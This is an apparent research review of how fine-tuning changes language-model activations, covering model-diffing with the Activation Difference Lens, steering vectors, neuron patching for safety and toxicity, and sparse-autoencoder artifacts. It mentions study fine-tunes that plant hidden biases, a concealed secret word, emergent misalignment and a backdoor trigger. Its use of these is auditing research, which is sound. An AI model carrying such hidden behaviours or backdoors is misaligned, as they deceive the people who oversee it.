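Which neurons are carriers also depends heavily on the input text. Pairs of constructs share a median of 13 percent of their carriers, and only three neurons are in all 169 sets. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern when they selected the most important 6.25 percent of neurons for subjects such as mathematics and medicine. The selected neurons overlapped by 58 to 74 percent between samples from the same subject, but by 15 to 24 percent between subjects.

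But these results don't rule out a few neurons that change by the same amount on every text. Wilam's method subtracts a neuron's average activation on one group of prompts from its average on another, which cancels any shift common to both groups, so even the neuron that changes most in the model could be missing from every carrier set.

The closest published figure to a top-k share for neurons comes from Wang and colleagues. At each checkpoint, they added up all the increases in neurons' importance since the previous checkpoint and computed how much of the total came from the 1 percent of neurons that gained most. This share averaged 26 percent in OLMo-7B and 49 percent in OLMoE. It would be about 7 percent if the changes were normally distributed around zero. Squaring the increases would make the shares higher. But the shares are based on neurons' importance for a set of facts, not their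 activations, and they leave out decreases. Choosing the top neurons by the same increases that make up the total also inflates their share. Even 1 percent of OLMo-7B's neurons is about 3,500, far more than the 90 whose silencing disabled Llama 3.1-8B on MMLU.

Weight changes do not appear to be concentrated in the carriers. In layer 12 of OpenCoder-1.5B, Wilam found that the carriers' weights moved about as far as those of random neurons, with a difference of at most 1.4 percent, as one would expect from Adam. Similar weight changes can still produce very different changes in activations, because the change in a neuron's activation also depends on whether the changes to its weights add up or cancel out for a given input.

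## Fine-tuning adds a shift that is the same for every input

Wilam's method for finding carriers subtracts any change that all prompts share. In fine-tuning, this shared change can be strong enough to identify what a developer trained the model on, even from unrelated text. This is the clearest known case of a change that doesn't depend on the input, but it doesn't establish whether a few coordinates hold that change.

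### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, introduced a method called the Activation Difference Lens. It needs the model before and after fine-tuning, but not the fine-tuning data:

1. Run both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary pretraining text, and save the middle layer's residual stream for the first five tokens.
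2. Subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's to get the change vectors.
3. Average the change vectors over all samples, separately for each of the five positions. Most of what depends on the particular text cancels out, which leaves the constant shift.
4. Translate each average into tokens. The logit lens treats the vector as the model's final activation and computes which tokens it favors. Patchscope inserts the vector into the fine-tuned model while it reads a prompt that repeats arbitrary words, and records which token the model predicts next.
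5. Steer the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of the average to every token's activation while it writes.

For a model trained on false cake-baking tips, Patchscope produced tokens such as "Culinary" and "masterful". Another model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences. When the researchers steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about coffee and cats.

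Minder and colleagues kept the first token, whose vector is unusually long, but they averaged each position separately, so its large values could not affect the other four averages. Before steering, they rescaled each average to the typical length of the fine-tuned model's activations, calculated without the first three tokens. Rescaling doesn't change the proportions among a vector's entries, so a coordinate that dominates the first token's shift still dominates it afterward.

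### How well the shift identifies a fine-tune

The study covered 33 fine-tunes of seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters:

| Kind of fine-tune | Number | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | 20 | One of five sets of false facts, such as the cake-baking tips |
| Emergent misalignment | 6 | Harmful advice on one subject, which also leads to bad behavior on others |
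| Taboo | 6 | To hide a secret word while giving hints about it |
| Subliminal learning | 1 | To love cats, from number sequences |

At the best of the five positions for each model, 20 to 80 percent of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were related to the fine-tuning subject. The average activations of either model alone produced far fewer related tokens.

The researchers then gave the tokens and steered texts to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. A second model graded its answer from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 meant roughly the right subject, and 4 or more required specifics. A comparison agent could question both models but saw nothing from their activations:

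| Agent | Questions allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the shift | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the shift | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without the shift | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues reran the test on three misaligned fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-7B in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). The lens received an average grade of 3.55, compared with 1.80 for an agent that could only question the models.

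Minder and colleagues measured the effect at positions up to 128 and found that later positions still carried information about the subject, though usually less than earlier ones. The massive activations at the start of a text therefore can't fully explain the effect.

### What happens without the shift

To test whether the shift affects predictions, Minder and colleagues reset the fine-tuned model's activations along the shift's direction to the original model's values. If u is the average change vector scaled to length 1, the new activation is

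h′ = h_ft − (u · (h_ft − h_base)) u

where h_ft and h_base are the two models' activations for the same token. They did this for three sets of false facts in three small models. On the fine-tuning documents, prediction error rose in all three models, and by much more than when they reset comparison directions. On ordinary pretraining text, error fell in Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, so the shift had been making those models worse at unrelated text.

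In Gemma-3-1B, error on ordinary text rose slightly, about as much as it did for the comparison directions. The researchers think this happened because the model's activations had moved so far overall that any such replacement would be disruptive.

This test resets everything that fine-tuning changed along u, including any part that varies from text to text. Subtracting the same fixed vector from every activation would remove only the constant shift.

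### Overfitting to one subject

Minder and colleagues suspect that the shift is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its error by favoring cakes on every input, because the training data includes no other topics where doing so would increase its error.

Their mixing experiment, which added ordinary web text to 40,000 fine-tuning documents, supports this. Adding just 4,000 web samples weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of web text and fine-tuning text, the agents no longer averaged above grade 2. With twice as much web text as fine-tuning text, resetting the shift had about half its former effect on the fine-tuning documents.

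The trace may have weakened partly because the models learned less. Llama-3.2-1B lost its readable trace at the smallest amount of web text, but it also learned the false facts less well. The misaligned fine-tunes are better evidence that the trace and the behavior can vary separately, because mixing in unrelated chats weakened the trace while the misalignment largely persisted.

Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data doesn't entirely remove the common change, either. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores that the original and fine-tuned models give to possible next tokens, and counted which tokens fine-tuning raised most often across unrelated texts. This method found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every mixture tested, up to two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning text. The fine-tuned model evidently still favors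 tokens related to the fine-tuning subject across many texts after the average activation difference has become hard to interpret.

Minder and colleagues found no clear trace of broad post-training when they compared the base and chat versions of three models, apart from a few Chinese phrases at one position in Qwen3-1.7B. Three models fine-tuned to interpret medical, food or satellite images showed a faint trace. The researchers conclude that readable traces are specific to narrow fine-tuning, and warn against treating narrowly fine-tuned models as realistic stand-ins for models that have had ordinary post-training.

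That conclusion is about whether people or models can read the shift, not how large it is. Chat training might add a large constant vector that represents, say, a polite tone, which a search for subject-related words could miss.

### How much of the change is constant

Averaging 10,000 change vectors always produces some vector, so the lens's success doesn't show what share of the change is constant. Minder and colleagues don't report that share.

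Measurements by Blasi Núñez and colleagues give a rough upper limit. They studied 20 Taboo fine-tunes of each of four models, using neutral prompts and prompts about the secret-word game. They rescaled all activations to the same length and divided the squared change by the spread between neutral prompts in the original model. A value of 1 would mean fine-tuning moved activations about as far as the activations for neutral prompts differ from one another.

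The squared length of an average can't exceed the average squared length, so the constant shift on neutral prompts is at most the whole change there. If the same shift also occurs on the game prompts, dividing the neutral figure by the game figure gives the largest share it could have:

| Model | Change on neutral prompts | Change on game prompts | Largest possible constant share on game prompts |
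|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.088 | 0.300 | 29% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.097 | 0.263 | 37% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.101 | 0.516 | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.177 | 0.720 | 25% |

The first two numeric columns are medians over the fine-tunes, and the last is inferred from them. Even so, most of the change on prompts about the fine-tuning subject seems specific to those prompts.

Kocher and colleagues also found input-dependent changes. They examined a version of Llama-3.3-70B that its developers had trained to have 52 hidden biases. One bias was to use color words in Spanish answers, and color tokens appeared when the researchers compared the models on Spanish or multilingual text.

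### Replacing a fine-tune with one vector

For some fine-tunes, adding the same vector to the original model's activations for every input has nearly the same effect as using the new weights.

Many developers fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. In the simplest case, rank 1, LoRA adds (a · z)b to a layer's output, where z is the layer's input and a and b are learned vectors. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a study of image and video generators, describes this as a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. If a · z barely varies between inputs, LoRA adds almost the same vector for all of them.

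Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found something close to this in Gemma 3 12B. Their tasks required a model to infer something its training data never states. For example, a model trained on the distances from "City 12345" to other cities must name the city. They trained a rank-64 LoRA on the MLP block of a single layer and recorded the vectors it added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost every pair of these 40 vectors had a cosine similarity near 1 in absolute value.

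The similarity score uses an absolute value, so a LoRA that added a vector on half the tokens and subtracted it on the other half would also score 1. A high score therefore shows that the change lies along one line, but not that it is the same for every token.

Replacing the LoRA with a single vector is the stronger test. Wang, Engels and colleagues trained such vectors from scratch, and these matched or beat LoRA on every task except one involving a backdoor, where both methods did poorly on the final test. Each vector was fixed, but the researchers added it only at tokens they chose, such as the city's code name or the last token before the answer. Vectors extracted from the trained LoRAs also worked, though less reliably.

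The backdoor task shows that a constant change can have effects that depend on the input. The model had to choose risky options only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Adding the same vector at the last token, whether or not the trigger was present, gave nearly perfect accuracy on new examples of the same kind. Restoring the original model's attention queries (the vectors that determine which earlier tokens a token attends to) eliminated the effect. The added vector apparently changes what later layers attend to, so an identical shift at one layer can lead to different changes in later layers depending on the prompt.

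A fixed vector can also replace fine-tuning on broader subjects. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) found that, for nearly all combinations of model and dataset, trained steering vectors improved mathematics scores about as much as full reinforcement learning. LoRA closed the remaining gap in most cases, so some fine-tunes need more than a fixed vector.

### A constant shift can still be spread out

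A shift that is the same for every text can be concentrated in a few coordinates or spread across all of them. In a model with 2,048 coordinates, moving a single coordinate by 4.5 would give a shift of almost the same length as moving every coordinate by 0.1. But the top ten coordinates would account for all of the first shift's squared length and only 0.5 percent of the second's.

The logit lens, Patchscope, steering and replacement all use the whole vector, so they could work whether the shift is concentrated in a few coordinates or spread across many. Neither Minder and colleagues nor Wang, Engels and colleagues seem to have published a breakdown by coordinate. Their results support the claim that some of the change is the same for every input, but they don't show that a few coordinates account for it.

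There is some reason to expect a wide spread at first, because Adam's scaling makes the entries of a steering vector that starts at zero nearly equal in size after one step. Entries with steady gradients then grow faster than the rest. After 100 steps, such an entry could reach 100 times the learning rate, whereas an entry whose gradients change sign at random would typically be around 10 times. If ten entries had steady gradients and the other 2,038 had random ones, those ten would account for about a third of the vector's squared length.

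Wang, Engels and colleagues retrained a vector for the same task with new random seeds, and the resulting vectors had low cosine similarity to one another. Two vectors confined to the same coordinate would have a cosine similarity of 1 or −1, so these vectors can't all be confined to the same coordinate.

The first token could be an exception because it has massive activations. In the survey of maximum activations described earlier, instruction tuning lowered one model's largest activation by about 8,700. A drop that large at one coordinate could account for most of the first token's shift, so a test for concentration should use later positions.

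This test would take little extra work, because the lens already computes the average change vectors. With 2,048 coordinates, a shift in a random direction has a top-ten share of about 5 percent, so only a much higher share would be evidence of concentration.

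## How few neurons or directions reproduce what fine-tuning changed

A large change in activations is not necessarily the change that produces a model's new behavior. Activation patching can test whether it is. Researchers run the original and fine-tuned models on the same text, copy selected activations from the fine-tuned model into the original, and see how much of the new behavior appears. The result is easiest to compare across studies as a share of the gain:

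share of the gain = (patched score − original score) / (fine-tuned score − original score)

If copying only the few units that changed most gives a share near 100 percent, those units are enough to carry the new behavior.

### Copying the directions that changed most

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, 2026) ran this test on questions such as "What month is four months after June?" Their 1,074 questions cover every case where the starting month's number plus the number of months added is at most 96. Llama-3.1-8B gets 36.3 percent of them right, and its accuracy drops quickly once the sum passes 12.

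The researchers trained two LoRAs on sums up to 24. One learned from the correct answers and raised accuracy to 71.9 percent. The other learned, without training on answers, to move the activations at layer 18 toward an idealized pattern of circles, on which numbers with the same remainder (after division by 10, for example) share a position. It reached 73.3 percent accuracy.

They then copied part of the change into the original model:

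1. Run both models on every question and save the residual stream at layer 18 for the last token.
2. Subtract to get one change vector per question.
3. Find the k directions that together hold the most squared change.
4. Replace the original model's activation along those k directions with the fine-tuned model's, leave the rest alone, and let the original model answer.

| Directions copied | From the LoRA trained on answers | From the LoRA trained on circles | Random directions |
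|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.1% | 49.2% | 36.4% |
| 4 | 57.3% | 53.7% | 36.4% |
| 16 | 65.5% | 68.9% | 36.5% |
| 64 | 71.3% | 73.0% | 37.2% |
| No patching (fine-tuned model) | 71.9% | 73.3% | |

Sixteen directions out of 4,096 reproduce 82 percent of the gain from one LoRA and 88 percent of the gain from the other. Sixty-four reproduce nearly all of it, and a single direction reproduces 50 and 35 percent, respectively.

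Copying the directions that changed most raised accuracy far more than copying directions chosen for what they were known to represent. Earlier research had identified planes at layer 18 in which the model represents numbers as circles, and both LoRAs made those circles sharper. But copying the activations in the planes that the second LoRA trained on, which span 14 dimensions, raised accuracy only from 36.3 to 37.3 percent, about as much as copying random directions.

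Within the 16 directions, the size of a part of the change was a less reliable guide to its effect on accuracy. The offset in the question explained 64 to 73 percent of the variance in the change vectors, and the sum explained 44 to 47 percent. (The two overlap because a larger offset usually means a larger sum.) Yet accuracy was still 60 to 63 percent when the researchers replaced each question's values along the 16 directions with the average for questions with the same sum, compared with 22 to 38 percent when they used the average for questions with the same offset.

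These results are about directions rather than single coordinates, and the study doesn't break the directions down by coordinate. It chose the directions and measured accuracy on the same questions, which favors the method. The top direction may also include some of the constant shift, because the researchers don't appear to have subtracted the average change first.

### A task that needs many more directions

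The same paper includes a second task with a less tidy result. The model reads text wrapped to a fixed width and has to predict where the next line break goes. Llama-3.1-8B misses by 13.5 characters on average. A LoRA trained only to shape the model's internal count of characters, with changes in the first six layers (0 to 5), cuts this to 7.3. Todd and colleagues copied its top directions at layer 5:

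| Directions copied at layer 5 | Average error in characters | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16.1 | −42% |
| 64 | 13.6 | −2% |
| 256 | 11.4 | 34% |
| 1,024 | 9.3 | 68% |
| All 4,096 | 7.3 | 100% |

At layer 5, copying 16 directions made the model worse, and copying a quarter of all directions recovered only two-thirds of the gain. At layers 14 to 20, 64 directions recovered two-thirds, possibly because the residual stream at layer 5 contains many changes that the model never uses for line breaks, while later layers have already extracted the useful part. With a LoRA trained on the correct line breaks, copying 64 directions at any layer from 8 onward recovered almost the whole gain.

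The number of directions needed depends on the task, the layer and the training method. Testing only month arithmetic at layer 18 would not have shown this variation.

### How much of the change one direction holds

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* measures how concentrated the change is in more ordinary fine-tuning. It updated all the weights of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B, separately on each of four tasks. The cosine similarity between activations before and after fine-tuning never fell below 0.96.

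The similarity was much lower for features than for raw activations. The study ran both sets of activations through a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model and compared the resulting lists of feature strengths. After training on natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another), their cosine similarity at layer 22 was 0.557.

The two figures are compatible. Suppose each activation is the sum of a component of length 10 that is the same for all texts and a perpendicular component of length 2 that depends on the text. If fine-tuning replaced the second component with an unrelated one of the same length, the cosine between the old and new activations would still be 100/104, or 0.96. A sparse autoencoder subtracts a fixed vector before it computes features, which can remove much of the shared component. It also sets any feature below a threshold to zero,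 so a small change in the activation can switch a feature on or off.

The study then collected change vectors from up to 2,000 tokens per task, subtracted their average, and found the directions with the most variance. Subtracting the average removes the constant shift, so what remains differs between tokens. To flag directions of interest, it moved the original activations a typical distance along each one and counted how many features switched on or off. These are the shares of variance held by the largest flagged direction:

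| Fine-tuning task | Layer 7 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 79% | 33% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 68% | 17% |
| Handling harmful requests | 89% | 20% |
| Calling software tools | 75% | 18% |

At layer 7, most of the change that varies between tokens lies along a single direction. The study does not test whether massive activations explain this apparently very strong concentration. They could, because the first token of each text can dominate a pooled measurement.

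This is plausible at layer 7 because ordinary tokens barely change there. The average cosine at the end of training was at least 0.996 on every task. The model also ran in bfloat16, so a massive activation could change only in large rounding steps. Repeating the analysis without the first token would settle the question.

The paper also concludes that safety training differs from other fine-tuning by affecting early layers unusually strongly, but the evidence seems thin. It found three times as many disrupted features at layer 7 as at layer 22, but it listed ten features for each flagged direction, so the ratio reflects only three flagged directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The study also did not measure the model's answers after moving its activations, so it can't show whether the leading direction affects behavior.

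### Copying the neurons that changed most

In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test of the claim for neurons. They first trained three models on example conversations, then made the models safer with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to raise the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones.

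To rank the MLP neurons, they had the model from before DPO answer a set of prompts, then ran the models from before and after DPO on the resulting text. They scored each neuron by the root mean square of the difference between its activations in the two models. This score is the square root of the mean squared change used for the top-k share, so both give the same ranking.

They then let the earlier model write new answers, and at each token replaced the activations of its top-ranked neurons with those of the DPO model on the same text. A separate model scored how harmful the answers were, with lower scores being safer. These are the results for the 20,000 neurons that changed most, on a set of harmful prompts called BeaverTails:

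| Model | Share of neurons copied | Before DPO | After copying | DPO model | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 5.7% | −2.4 | −12.0 | −11.8 | 102% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.4% | −7.6 | −13.3 | −13.5 | 97% |
| Gemma-7B | 2.9% | −8.2 | −12.6 | −13.6 | 81% |

On three other sets of harmful prompts, the share of the gain recovered ranged from 67 to 104 percent. Chen and colleagues report recovering over 90 percent of DPO's safety, apparently by comparing final scores rather than improvements. A later version of the paper, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, also reports that about 5 percent of neurons recover over 90 percent of safety performance.

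Copying 20,000 random neurons, with the same number in each layer, had no effect. The sets of top-ranked neurons overlapped by more than 95 percent across five training runs with different random seeds. These results are good evidence that the neurons that change most can also be the ones that matter.

Still, 20,000 neurons is a large number, and patching overstates how much they do on their own. The copied activations come from a full run of the DPO model, so the activation of a neuron in layer 25 reflects changes in all the earlier layers, including changes in neurons outside the top 20,000. The experiment shows that copying these neurons' activations is enough to reproduce most of the safer behavior, but not that DPO could have produced it by changing these neurons alone.

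The training method also affects which neurons change most. The researchers used (IA)³, which multiplies activations by learned factors and leaves the original weights unchanged, and applied it only to MLP blocks. Multiplying an activation of 10 by 1.1 changes it by 1, while the same factor changes an activation of 0.1 by only 0.01, so neurons that were already very active tend to rank high. The researchers did not test full fine-tuning, which can also change the attention blocks and the neurons' output vectors.

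Training for helpfulness and training for safety change many of the same neurons but set them to different values, so knowing which neurons changed also isn't enough to tell what a model has learned. When the researchers used DPO to make the models more helpful instead of safer, about 15,000 of the top neurons were the same as in safety training. Copying the activations of these shared neurons from the helpful Llama2-7B into the safe one raised its helpfulness score by 9.3 points, but it also raised its harm score by 9.7. Training on reasoning or on extracting information produced much less similar rankings of neurons.

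### When the effect is spread over half the neurons

DPO can also work through changes that are individually tiny. According to an earlier explanation, DPO reduces toxic language by turning down a few neurons that promote toxic words. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in four models. They trained a classifier to separate toxic from harmless text, which gave them a direction for toxicity in the residual stream. They selected the 256 neurons whose output vectors were most similar to that direction, then set these neurons in the original model to their average activations after DPO.

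This had little effect, so they tried a much larger set, consisting of every neuron whose contribution along the toxicity direction fell during DPO. These neurons belong to four groups. Their output vectors point either toward or away from toxicity, and their activations before DPO were either positive or negative. In Llama-3.1-8B, the four groups have 239,460 members, about half of all its MLP neurons. The table shows how much of DPO's reduction in toxicity each set reproduced:

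| Model | 256 most toxic neurons | All four groups |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 24% | 121% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 16% | 117% |

Some figures exceed 100 percent, probably because the four groups leave out the neurons that DPO moved toward toxicity. No single group accounts for the effect in Llama. Copying just the group of about 61,000 toxic neurons with positive activations produced only 3 percent of the reduction.

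Many small changes can matter more than one large change when they add up along a shared direction. Suppose 250,000 neurons each move the residual stream by 0.001 away from toxicity, and one other neuron moves it by 10. The single neuron accounts for 99.75 percent of the neurons' squared changes (100 out of 100.25), but the others together move the stream 25 times as far, by 250. Measuring the share of squared change in the top k neurons would therefore pick out the single neuron and miss most of the effect.

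Without any fine-tuning, Yang and colleagues shifted the activations of 55 percent of Llama's neurons by 1 percent each, in whichever direction reduced toxicity. The model's toxicity score fell from 0.496 to 0.241, the same score as after DPO.

The patch copied average activations, so it set each neuron to the same value for every prompt. Much of the effect, like the constant shift in narrow fine-tuning, doesn't seem to depend on the details of the text.

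This is compatible with the results on safety neurons because Yang and colleagues selected neurons by what they promote or by the direction in which they changed, not by the size of the change alone. The 20,000 neurons that changed most in their models might have reproduced much more of the effect than the 256 most toxic ones. The studies also differ in training method, in the behavior they measured, and in whether they copied averages or token-by-token values. A direct comparison would require ranking neurons by change in a fully fine-tuned model and patching increasing numbers of them, which neither study did.

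### Existing neurons and features in new roles

If fine-tuning mostly reuses what pretraining built, the original model should already contain the units that carry the new behavior. Patching gives some support for this. When Chen and colleagues copied the same 20,000 neurons' activations into the original Llama2-7B, which had not been fine-tuned, its harm score on BeaverTails fell from 2.2 to −7.2. The new activations evidently worked with the original model's other weights without further training.

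Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, compared neuron activity in general and medical models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3.5 families as they processed biomedical articles. They recorded each neuron as on or off and measured how many edits would turn one model's pattern into the other's. This number was small at every layer, although it rose sharply in the last layers of the Llama models.

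However, this measure records only whether each neuron is on or off, so a neuron whose activation rises from 0.1 to 10 counts as unchanged. The researchers also used Levenshtein distance, which can understate the difference because it allows insertions and deletions. For example, the patterns 010101 and 101010 disagree at all six positions, but their Levenshtein distance is only 2. The result suggests that medical fine-tuning leaves most neurons' on-off behavior unchanged, but it doesn't show how far their activations moved or whether a few neurons account for the change.

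In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning recombines existing features and changes when they are active, instead of creating new ones. Consistent with this, sparse autoencoders trained on base models reconstructed the activations of base and chat models about equally well. They also found features that had come to respond to harmful instructions in the chat models, and confirmed by intervening on them that these features help produce refusals.

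Feature drift would explain how raw activations can stay similar while the list of active features changes a lot. It also suggests that much of the change depends on the input. For example, a refusal feature that becomes active on harmful requests would add its direction to the change vector on those requests, but would add little on a recipe or a poem. The change could then be concentrated in a few directions for each kind of text, but those directions could differ between kinds.

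### Why sparse weight updates do not imply sparse activation change

Reinforcement learning leaves most weights unchanged, so it may seem like the best candidate for concentrated change. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that training changed only 5 to 30 percent of the weights across ten models and seven algorithms, including DPO. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that 70 to 95 percent of weights stayed the same, within a small tolerance, after reinforcement learning, compared with about 5 to 15 percent after supervised fine-tuning.

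But the changed weights are spread across many neurons. Mukherjee and colleagues found that nearly all weight matrices receive similarly sparse updates. Each neuron takes every coordinate of the residual stream as input, and a change in any of its input weights can change its activation, so sparse updates can still change every neuron's activation. If training changed a random 10 percent of the weights in a model with 4,096 coordinates, each neuron would have about 410 changed input weights, and the chance that a given neuron had none would be 0.9⁴⁰⁹⁶, or about 1 in 10¹⁸⁷.

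Changing only a small fraction of the weights mainly makes the change in activations smaller. If each changed weight moves by the same amount in a random direction, changing 10 percent of a neuron's input weights shifts its input by about 32 percent (the square root of 0.1) as much as changing all of them. This is true of every neuron, so the change is spread just as widely.

The rank of an update is more informative than the number of weights it changes. For the same inputs, an update of rank r can change a matrix's output along at most r independent directions. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the updates were nearly full-rank, so they could move the output in almost any direction. But rank doesn't measure the size of the change in each direction, so a few directions could still account for most of it.

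A rank-1 update can change every weight in a matrix, but it moves the matrix's output along only one direction. So although supervised fine-tuning changes more weights than reinforcement learning does, its activation changes aren't necessarily more spread out.

Even a low-rank update at one layer can cause a complicated change in later layers. Todd and colleagues' LoRA trained on circles made only rank-1 updates to the three weight matrices of a single MLP block, at layer 4. By layer 18, after the nonlinear steps in between, the top direction of change accounted for only part of the gain in accuracy. In Yang and colleagues' models, DPO barely changed each neuron's output vector (the cosine similarity between before and after was 0.99), yet activations shifted across all the MLP neurons.

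## What concentrated change does to interpretability tools

Most tools for comparing and reading activations measure similarity or error by squared length. When a few coordinates make up most of a vector's length, the results depend mostly on those coordinates, and the tools can miss large changes in the others.

### Cosine similarity

Timkey and van Schijndel showed in 2021 that a few "rogue dimensions" dominate the cosine similarity between the vectors a language model produces for words in context. Suppose each vector has 1,000 coordinates, one of which is always 300 while the others are 1 or −1 at random. Two unrelated words would then have a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (90,000/90,999), compared with about 0 without the large coordinate.

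Cosine similarity between checkpoints has the same weakness. As in the earlier fine-tuning example, it can stay high even if training replaces everything except the largest coordinate. It can also fall sharply when little besides that coordinate changes. Setting the large coordinate to zero and leaving the other 999 alone would lower the cosine to about 0.10. The cosine is therefore hard to interpret unless one also computes it without the largest coordinates. Subtracting the average activation beforehand removes a coordinate that has the same value at every token, but not massive activations, which appear at only a few tokens.

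### One direction holds most of the variance

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports a similar distortion in sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Delisle and Tan ran ten models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on Wikipedia text and looked for the direction along which middle-layer activations vary most. That direction accounted for between 70 percent (in Gemma-2-9B) and 99.9 percent (in Qwen-2.5-7B) of the variance. They attribute this concentration to massive activations.

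The leading direction's dominance comes from training. At layer 6 of Pythia-160M, it held 92 percent of the variance in the trained model but about 4 percent in three untrained ones. In the trained model, its share rose from 5 percent in the embeddings to 59 percent after layer 2 and 93 percent after layer 3, then fell to 6 percent after the final normalization. In Pythia-410M, three coordinates make up nearly all of the length of the sink token's activation vector, so the dominant direction in Pythia models probably lies mostly along a few coordinates.

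Like the earlier estimates for Pythia, these shares are higher in short texts. Delisle and Tan cut their texts off at 128 tokens. When they evaluated a publicly released SAE for Pythia-160M, the direction's share was 88 percent with 128-token texts, 67 percent with 512 tokens and 33 percent with 2,049.

### How a good score hides errors

Researchers usually score a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by the share of activation variance it explains. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but only 67 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction.

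The size of this gap follows from a short derivation. Let w be the dominant direction's share of the variance, p the fraction of the variance along it that the SAE fails to explain, and q the unexplained fraction of everything else. The total unexplained fraction is

u = w·p + (1 − w)·q

The SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so p is close to zero and u ≈ (1 − w)·q. Rearranging gives

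q / u ≈ 1 / (1 − w)

If w is 0.7, the error outside the direction is 3.3 times the reported error. If w is 0.99, it is 100 times the reported error. In the nine models where Delisle and Tan checked the formula, it was accurate to within 0.2 percent. These are five of them:

| Model | Share of variance along the direction | Variance explained overall | Unexplained outside the direction | Understatement factor |
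|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 14.1% | 32 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 99.1% | 22.7% | 26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 25.5% | 31 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% | 892 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

If one direction held 95 percent of the squared change in a model's activations between two checkpoints, a method that reproduced only that direction would score 95 percent and miss all the other changes.

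The gap is much smaller in many released SAEs, partly because their developers rescale each token's vector or leave out extreme tokens. The median factor was at most 1.05 for Llama Scope, Google's Gemma Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, but 2.1 for the newer Gemma Scope 2.

### The most important features fail to recur

Massive activations also distort rankings of feature importance. Delisle and Tan trained several sparse autoencoders on each model with different random seeds. They measured a feature's importance by how much next-token loss rose when they set the feature to zero. They counted a feature as recurring if another run contained a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it.

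In GPT-2, the most important features were less likely than random ones to recur in another run, although one would expect them to be the easiest to find again. An average of 47 of the 50 most important features failed to recur, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. In the five worst-affected models, the average for the most important features ranged from 43.5 to 48.

An SAE can build a single direction in infinitely many ways. For example, two features can point 60 degrees to either side of the dominant direction. At equal strength, their sideways parts cancel, and their sum points exactly along it. The sideways parts can lie along any line at right angles to the dominant direction, so each training run can settle on a different pair. In practice, each SAE used between 38 and 106 such features, about 1 percent of its total. Delisle and Tan call these features "tiles".

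Setting one tile to zero can cause a large error because the tiles' components at right angles to the dominant direction no longer cancel out. In the two-feature example, reconstructing a vector of length 1,000 requires each feature to have a strength of 1,000. Removing one leaves an error of 866 at right angles to the dominant direction, where the original vector had no component. The loss can then rise sharply even if the removed feature has no meaning of its own.

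To test this explanation, Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways part of each top-50 feature and left the dominant direction intact. In four models, this did 88 to 100 percent as much damage as removing the whole feature. Ablation can therefore cause damage by breaking a cancellation inside the tool, and such damage is weak evidence about what the language model uses.

### Removing the direction before training

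Delisle and Tan propose a remedy they call "bypass":

1. Subtract the average activation and find the dominant direction.
2. Measure how far each activation extends along that direction, and subtract that part.
3. Train the SAE on what is left.
4. When using the SAE, add the removed part and the average back to its output.

The last step matters because the language model still depends on the direction. Holding its value at the overall average raised Llama-3.1-8B's loss from 2.60 to 4.61 nats. Using the average for each token position left the loss at 2.60, so in this model the direction carries almost no information specific to the text. In Qwen-2.5-7B, using the position averages raised the loss from 2.58 to 4.44.

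Bypass made the important features much more reproducible in the seven models where they had recurred less often than features in general. The table gives the share of features that recurred in another run:

| Model | All features, ordinary SAE | Top 50, ordinary SAE | Top 50, with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 47% | 5.5% | 73% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 63% | 6% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 39.5% | 94.5% |
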